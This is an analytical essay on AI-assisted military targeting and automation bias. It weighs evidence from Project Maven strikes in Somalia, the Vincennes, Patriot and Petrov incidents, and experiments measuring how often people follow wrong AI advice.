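Airwars published the most direct attempt so far, a study of American strikes in Somalia, with the news site The Intercept on 18 November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) begins with a strike in Syria that shows how better detection can lead to more harm. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

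The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software worked as intended by finding a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the fatal mistake was the judgement about who was inside. Nobody would have had to make that judgement if the software had not detected the vehicle.

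Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, on which Shabibi relies for the history. Airwars, which collects local reports of strikes and deaths, compared the two years before and after that date, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

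Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is statistically weak. Only about nine of the earlier 64 strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, and with numbers that small the share could easily have risen to one in five by chance.

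Even the increase in strikes may have had little to do with Maven. Shortly before the system arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Each of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large sample of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

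A stronger study would compare strikes from the same months, under the same rules, with and without Maven. Outsiders can almost never tell which strikes used it. In February 2024, the military said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped with particular strikes, in Iraq and Syria. Local reports said the strikes in Iraq killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

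The counts also have weaknesses. Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in only four years, which is more than the page's minimum for the whole period, so the study probably includes some incidents that the page's narrower category leaves out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warned that Airwars seemed to have attributed other forces' strikes to the United States in its 2023 data. That warning concerned a later and more crowded battlefield, but similar misattribution could have inflated the earlier counts too.

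The official figures are far lower. In early 2020 US Africa Command said that its attacks in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command had tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Both officially acknowledged deaths came after Maven arrived, but two are too few to support a conclusion either way.

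The 2026 article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures for Somalia.

Maven has also changed a great deal since 2017, so the study is poor evidence that today's version endangers civilians. Manson reports that its first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had collected thousands of hours of drone footage to train them. The study does weaken the claim that the software has protected civilians from the start, because a large reduction in harm should have shown up in the death toll unless looser rules and a faster campaign offset it.

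## The view that training and organisation decide the outcome

In Gaza the amount of checking changed when the Israeli army changed a rule, and strikes in Somalia rose after Washington loosened several of its own. Some researchers think choices like these matter more than the software. They argue that the same software can help or harm, depending on how an armed force prepares its users and what it rewards them for. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who has also run an emerging-technology office at the Pentagon, holds this view, as do Lauren Kahn and Emelia Probasco of CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

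People who hold this view share the critics' doubts about human approval. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to fix this, because they control their own training, equipment testing and procedures.

Good preparation sometimes means teaching people not to intervene. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, they must "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. A rule that a person must always control the machine would make these launches more dangerous. It is hard to know when users should hold back,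 as these pilots do, and when they should step in. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, treats this as the central problem, ahead of any technical one.

### Three levels

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) sort the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation.

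At the user level, the outcome depends on how well people know a technology and how confident they are in it and in themselves. In 2016 Tesla's president tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. Weeks later a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. According to research by Horowitz and Kahn, among others, people who know nothing about a technology may reject it, while those who know a little tend to overrate it. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it leaves people feeling competent. The CSET report recommends qualification standards that require users to show what they understand.

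Technical design includes what the screen shows, how alarms sound and whether the user can overrule the machine. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop a pilot from making a dangerous manoeuvre, while Boeing's usually warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both companies have good safety records but have had disasters when pilots did not understand what the automation was doing. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot shut off. The crew received many alerts at once, stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people.

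The organisational level covers written guidance, procedures, inspections, incentives and informal habits. An organisation can make up for weaknesses at the other levels, for example by barring unqualified users from working alone or by warning crews about a confusing display.

The framework lists causes without weighting them, so it cannot by itself establish that organisation decides the outcome. The CSET report supports that claim mainly by comparing two American air defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both find and track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and guide interceptors to them. Crews using each system have killed people they had no reason to attack.

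### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later the crew shot the airliner down. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could reconstruct those minutes in detail because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data and the buttons the crew pressed.

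The misidentification began with a transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. When an operator selected the airliner on a console, the query equipment did not follow it automatically and kept monitoring the area near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew had reason to believe this because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

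Aegis recorded no military code from the airliner and showed it climbing throughout. But as the airliner came closer, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, although his own display showed the opposite. The ship's senior air warfare officer passed this report to the captain without looking at his own display. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything" to him "because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. The captain, who was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested that the explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a mind convinced of a story distorts the facts that don't fit it.

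According to the inquiry's papers, Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and codes, and people had to work out what they meant. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Some accounts, including the CSET report, say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the papers don't support that claim. The crew failed to use correct data, but they didn't overrule advice to hold fire, so the case is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it first appears.

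Even the altitude error has another possible explanation. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, writes that the captain asked about the aircraft by an old track number, 4474, which the computers had since given to an American jet descending towards a carrier. The reply that 4474 was descending was correct, but it described the jet, not the airliner. The inquiry found that the airliner's later number, 4131, never referred to two aircraft at once, which does not rule out Cox's account. If Cox is right, the crew did rely on the system's data at the crucial moment, and the software's reuse of track numbers contributed to their mistake.

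There is good evidence that organisation mattered. The Navy sent Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, so the ship missed two of the usual preparatory exercises. The captain had also reorganised the control room, giving responsibility for the air picture to an officer who had to handle radio reports as well. On the day, the coordinator was an inexperienced officer. The petty officer thought the coordinator was weak and took the lead himself. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, concluded that the arrangement had removed a double check.

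The crew's recent experience may have misled them too. Well over a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf each week, but few had looked suspicious enough to challenge. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, and only two of the aircraft were airliners. An officer could reasonably have learned that a challenged aircraft was almost always military, but this experience gave no guidance about an airliner that took off late, in the middle of a gunfight.

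However, the Navy had rated the ship at its highest level of readiness, and the inquiry judged the crew's training adequate. The investigators also disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the matter with so little time left.

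### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified friendly aircraft as missiles, killing three aircrew. In another incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes, including a poor system for recognising friendly aircraft and weak links between batteries and the rest of the force. It also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

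According to the board, that training suited a heavy missile attack, when people have seconds to respond and automatic operation makes sense. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. Sixty Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could cause deaths.

The same numbers show that operators can have good reason to doubt the warnings of an extremely accurate system. Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, but two of the 11 supposed missiles that crews engaged were friendly aircraft, nearly one in five. Operators who had learned only that errors were rare would have trusted a missile warning far more than they should have.

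*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the Army came to this point. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was delighted with the results. The Army then put less experienced people in the crews and cut their training. Hawley warned about over-reliance in a 1992 paper, without effect. After the 2003 deaths, a specialist on the Army's investigating team said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

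After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to restore human control. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not realise that this removed the human check, because he did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18.

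### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

Kahn and colleagues' CSET report compares the two systems because their crews can choose between similar levels of automation. The crew can identify contacts by hand, let the system identify them, or let it fire at anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it.

| | **Patriot (Army)** | **Aegis (Navy)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal use** | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a contact, even in an automatic mode |
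| **Training** | Critics found "rote drills" and little practice in judgement | A 1991 manual warned that equipment might malfunction and stressed the crew's own responsibility |
| **Lean** | Towards the machine | Towards the crew |
| **Fatal error** | In 2003 crews accepted or failed to stop attacks on friendly aircraft | In 1988 a crew did not use correct data about an airliner |

The contrast fits the view well, since each service made the kind of mistake you would expect from its habits. The CSET report adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person to act did not help crews that had learned to agree with the system.

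The comparison is weaker as proof, partly because the two services had different jobs. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for thought than aircraft do. The accidents were also 15 years apart, and there were too few to show which approach leads to more mistakes. The Navy manual came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the shootdown and is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

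The manual also shows that distrusting a machine does not necessarily make people slower to shoot. It warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to send aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice could distrust the equipment, as the Navy wanted, and still shoot down an airliner.

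### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Petrov's refusal to believe a missile warning seems at first to show one man's judgement prevailing over both his machine and his organisation. He was under much the same pressure as the Vincennes crew. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American launch. The alarm fitted the retaliation that Soviet forces were watching for, but Petrov didn't accept it.

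The Soviet Union published no inquiry like the one into Vincennes, so much of what outsiders know comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He knew that Oko was new and had doubts about it, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He said his training had led him to expect a massive attack, but Oko showed only five missiles. This partly supports the training view, because he had something besides the screen to judge by.

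His organisation gets less credit. Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought the professional soldiers he worked with would have passed the alarm on. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook properly.

Petrov was also less certain than popular accounts suggest, and later put the odds that the attack was real at roughly even. His choice made sense at those odds only because reporting a false alarm might have started a nuclear war, while staying silent about a real attack would have delayed the response by minutes. If the missiles had been real, people might now cite him as an officer who ignored a working machine.

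### When a sceptic has to go along

An organisation can make people without automation bias behave as if they had it. Patriot's default mode, which was automatic, had this effect. In automatic mode the missile fires unless the operator intervenes, so an operator who is unsure about a target has to act within seconds, against normal procedure and the expectations of the rest of the crew. In manual mode, the same operator could prevent a launch by doing nothing. Hawley thinks the crews of 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it.

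A group can have a similar effect without any rule. On Vincennes one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label. Three other crew members supported the report that it was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. Three people who judge separately and each catch half of all errors will together miss only one in eight. If two of them defer to the third, the group misses half, though the captain still hears three people agree.

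Cox describes the same deference between ships. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of radar emissions that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis radar gave Vincennes a better picture, but the Aegis data also supported his conclusion.

The CSET report describes a more extreme civilian case at the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had good reason to dispute the figures, but the Post Office trusted its software over them, which led to 736 wrongful prosecutions. Training the sub-postmasters would not have helped, because they already doubted the figures and had no power to act on their doubts.

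An organisation's response to a mistake also teaches its people how to behave next time. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer for not stopping the missile after launch, which Hawley considered unfair because the officer had acted as trained. The air warfare officer on Vincennes received a private letter of censure for failing to check what he told his captain, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The captain received a medal at the end of his tour. There may have been good reasons to be lenient with people who had minutes to act in a battle, but the leniency did little to show other officers that checking the display mattered.

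Most of the proposed remedies try to make disagreement normal. After an inquiry criticised the flawed intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British Ministry of Defence issued a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which tells staff that anyone may challenge a plan and explains how. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* suggests giving each unit a responsible AI officer, who would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes much as safety officers record accidents. An independent team can also argue against the system's output. Commanders may ignore the team if it is too distant from them, but it may start to share their assumptions if it is too close. These remedies suit targets planned in advance better than quick decisions, such as whether to fire on an aircraft nine miles away.

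### Limits that training may not remove

The most damaging doubts come from Hawley, who spent decades trying to make the training approach work. He accepts that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, but he no longer knows what adequate training would be. People supervising a reliable machine must stay alert for long periods when nothing happens and understand the whole situation well enough to intervene at once when something does. An Army general described the task to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are so bad at this that demanding it of them is often unreasonable.

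After 2003, the Army taught crews that Patriot could be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and added more checks before firing. But it did not lengthen the training much, so it is unclear from the later record whether Hawley's pessimism is right or whether the Army has never given crews enough preparation to test it.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a similar, older dispute between two schools of thought about military accidents. Normal accidents theory holds that some systems are bound to fail. Trouble that spreads quickly requires a central authority to take charge, but only people on the spot understand a complex system well enough to respond, and no organisation can fully meet both needs. Scholars of high-reliability organisations point instead to American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, whose crews run dangerous technology with very few accidents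 because they learn from failures and defer to experienced operators. The training view depends heavily on the second school being right about AI too.

Ding thinks both schools begin their analysis too late. He argues that officials and contractors made the decisive choices years earlier, when they designed the software with little input from its users and so set them up to fail. The older cases offer a good deal of support for this view. Vincennes's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and its query equipment did not follow the selected aircraft. According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft.

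Ding gives one example that is especially hard to blame on the crew. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the software lose precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Better drills would not have revealed the fault to the operators, but talking to the programmers might have.

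*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, groups the Vincennes and Patriot cases with the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. It treats the difficulties as "inherent to human-machine interaction". Similar disasters under such different forces suggest a problem that no single army's training created. But these cases are all failures, so they can't show how often well-prepared crews avoided such disasters.

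Kahn and Probasco could accept much of this. Design is one of their three levels, and they write that accidents remain possible whatever an organisation does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise ask for both comprehensive training and more reliable software. The disagreement is about how much training and software each improve safety. Past accidents can't easily settle it, because after any disaster an investigator can find some training that the crew lacked, and the view can then explain every outcome. A fairer test would be to give the same machine to people with different preparation and count their errors. This is one reason controlled studies, such as one at the US military academy at West Point, are appealing.

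Ding's one success story suggests that training people and redesigning software may not be entirely separate options. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force used planning software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which built programs in short cycles and revised them as users reported problems. Ding credits this approach with reducing the risk of accidents. It requires users who know enough to notice when something is wrong, and an organisation that gets their complaints to a programmer before the next flight.

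## Whether people follow wrong advice when identifying targets

In an experiment, unlike an accident inquiry, researchers can choose which advice is wrong and count how many people follow it. Earlier experiments on automation bias mostly used small groups of Americans and rarely gave them a military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and others later repeated the experiment at West Point.

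### The aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia in 2022. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to identify it.

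All participants started with five practice rounds, with a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback. These rounds taught them the task and gave them an idea of how good they were at it. On average they got 2.65 of the five right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so switching answers after advice in this experiment is not necessarily a sign of bias.

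Participants then completed ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that its testing and training were still under way. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or switch. In about one round in nine, they got no recommendation, only a notice that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

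The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of how the algorithm was labeled. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" was therefore no more accurate than one described as unfinished, though participants could not know this.

People answered before they saw the advice, so if they then switched answers, that is good evidence that the advice changed their minds. But an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and the truck at the same time. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway, so the experiment could understate how much advice influences an analyst who never forms a view without it.

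Participants switched their answers after 23% of recommendations, and slightly more often in the harder rounds. When the advice came from an AI, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

The testing label raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points. People switched most often for a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect an algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a human analyst when both are still in testing. The label hardly affected how participants with below-median trust in AI responded to an algorithm, but those with more trust were much more willing to follow one described as well tested.

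### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

The idea that people who know a little about AI rely on it most comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. To test this idea, Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI using two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI products.

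The results followed the predicted curve. With other characteristics held constant, people with the lowest background scores switched to an AI's answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest.

The curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not by itself show that experts judge better. Someone who ignored all advice would look like an expert. Among people who had got fewer than three practice rounds right, Horowitz and Kahn also compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that created one. About half were corrections for people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for people with a lot. So the participants with more background in AI chose better when to change their minds, even though they were poor at recognising aircraft.

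The curve is based on few people at the high end of the background scores. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters had background scores below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured people's existing knowledge rather than teaching them. People who have learned a lot about AI may be more careful in general, so the curve can't establish that a course would make a soldier more discerning. It does give some support to the worry that a short course could leave people at the curve's peak.

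### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with West Point cadets, who are training to be Army officers. The director of a compulsory course on international relations invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

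To measure automation bias, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | **West Point cadets** | **Similar civilians** |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

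The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians on both measures. The adjusted figures are about twice the raw ones mainly because they use a different denominator. The raw shares divide the errors by all the counted trials, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice (8%), and the civilians made their 143 in roughly 796 (18%).

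The adjusted figures come from a statistical model of 870 trials, all with wrong advice. The model also allows for differences in AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, but these hardly change the result. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 4% to 12% for the cadets and 15% to 21% for the civilians.

The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander, because the raw 3.9% depends on how often the adviser was wrong, and few armed forces would field software that is wrong half the time. If a system were wrong once in 20 recommendations and its users still followed 8.3% of the wrong ones, they would follow wrong advice about four times in every 1,000 recommendations. But users might check such an accurate system less carefully and follow more than 8.3% of its wrong recommendations.

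The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as well tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. The label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated reliance. Paying attention to an adviser's testing is sensible, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the label had no connection with accuracy. Outside the laboratory, a soldier who relies on test results depends on how good the tests were, and a label wouldn't reveal gaps such as the weather missing from DASH 3.

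### Why the cadets did better

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as a success for training. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and its theme for the academic year of the experiment was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

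However, the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and civilians. If lessons about AI explained the gap, you would expect participants with a stronger background in AI to make fewer errors. They did not in the model, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for AI background. Attitudes to AI and practice scores had no clear effect either.

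Other explanations are therefore still possible. West Point selects its students, and they may take a military task more seriously than people filling in an online survey. They also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and someone who can see that a wing tip is the wrong shape doesn't need to know anything about AI to reject bad advice. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for nationality.

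The two surveys were three years apart, and in that time AI chatbots became part of everyday life. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because people don't need to know about technology to recognise an aircraft from its wings. That is true of people's first answers, but less clearly true of their decisions to switch answers after getting advice. Three years of using chatbots might have made people trust AI advice more, or taught them that it can sound confident and still be wrong.

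The cadets were also not yet officers. They were about 22, and most had no experience of command or of a ten-hour shift in a targeting cell. Horowitz told Defense One that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". He thought the result suggested that training against automation bias could work, a weaker claim than the headline's. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, older officers and other services.

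The experiment measured only errors of commission. Every test round showed one aircraft and asked for an answer, so the results don't show how cadets would search a video in which Maven had marked one truck and missed another.

### Good advice that people did not take

Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to reject correct advice less often than the civilians did, but the two groups rejected it at almost the same rate. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not also protect them from algorithm aversion. They also concluded that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

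The figures are weaker evidence of aversion than they look. As the paper acknowledges, a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The count also seems wrong. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. They got 77% of practice rounds right, so it is hard to believe that they were so often wrong at first and then refused to be corrected.

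A likelier explanation is that many of these cadets had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them. According to the paper, the analysis covered advice that contradicted the participant, but the totals fit all the AI advice in the easier rounds. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 of those rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of them, or 519, close to the 516 trials counted. Advice counted as followed only if the person switched answers, so a cadet who was right all along would appear to have rejected good advice.

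If so, the 44.4% greatly overstates algorithm aversion, and the groups may differ even though their results look similar. Cadets who were usually right at first had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the same number of refusals to switch could mean that they accepted more of the corrections they needed. The count of wrong advice followed is more reliable, because it includes only cases where someone changed a right answer to a wrong one.

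### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to the AI much more often in two experiments with a harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports both experiments, in which participants imagined directing an armed drone. The first used 135 people at an American university, nearly all students, and the second used 423 American adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

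In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the place as holding enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could process images but might make mistakes. It actually didn't process the images, and disagreed at random in half the trials.

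When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. They reversed their decisions about firing at similar rates. Reversing their answers made them much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1% of initial answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers after a disagreement were. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

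These rates are far higher than the 23% in the aircraft experiment partly because the denominators again differ. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers all advice, including advice that matched the person's first answer. Participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so over all trials they switched about 30% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. Both rates are still well above 23%, and more than twice the cadets' overall rate of 14%.

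Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what people could check. A cadet in an easier round could compare the wing tips in the picture with the guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. Those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it. An officer who can replay the drone video is more like the cadet, while one who has only a name and a score from Lavender is much like Holbrook's participants.

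The robot also put more pressure on participants than a line of text would, but this explains little of the effect. It repeated its disagreement if they held out and thanked them if they changed their minds. In the second experiment, some participants worked with a machine that showed its answers in a text box and did not react to theirs, and they still reversed 65.1% of the answers it disagreed with.

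Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and the label fits in that the advice was worthless. It is less clear that participants should have known this. They never learned which answers were right, and the second group rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. A perfect adviser would disagree about three times in 12 with someone who was right 72% of the time, whereas the robot disagreed six times. A participant who kept count might have become suspicious, but six disagreements would have seemed normal to one who thought they were doing little better than guessing.

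These experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. People who are unsure of their memory might defer just as often to a confident colleague. The captain of Vincennes did this when he acted on his crew's report that the airliner was descending. The experiments are strong evidence that bad advice can overwhelm uncertain people, but they can't show that AI advice does this more than human advice. In the aircraft experiment, which did compare human and AI advisers, the difference was small.

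Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire, at least when the participants are civilians in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying targets. It also differs from the task in experiments in Israel, where participants decided whether to approve a strike on a target that others had already identified.

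A rule to ignore AI whenever the evidence is unclear would lose its main benefit. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment that varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability, found that a highly reliable aid improved accuracy only when the task was hard, because people needed no help with the easy version. Good advice is therefore most valuable on hard tasks, where users are also least able to recognise bad advice.

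### Steady systems and high accuracy

Random advice is an extreme case, and armed forces hope to buy systems that are nearly always right. Some researchers think that higher accuracy makes over-reliance more likely. Kahn and colleagues infer this from a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was "constantly highly accurate" than when its accuracy varied.

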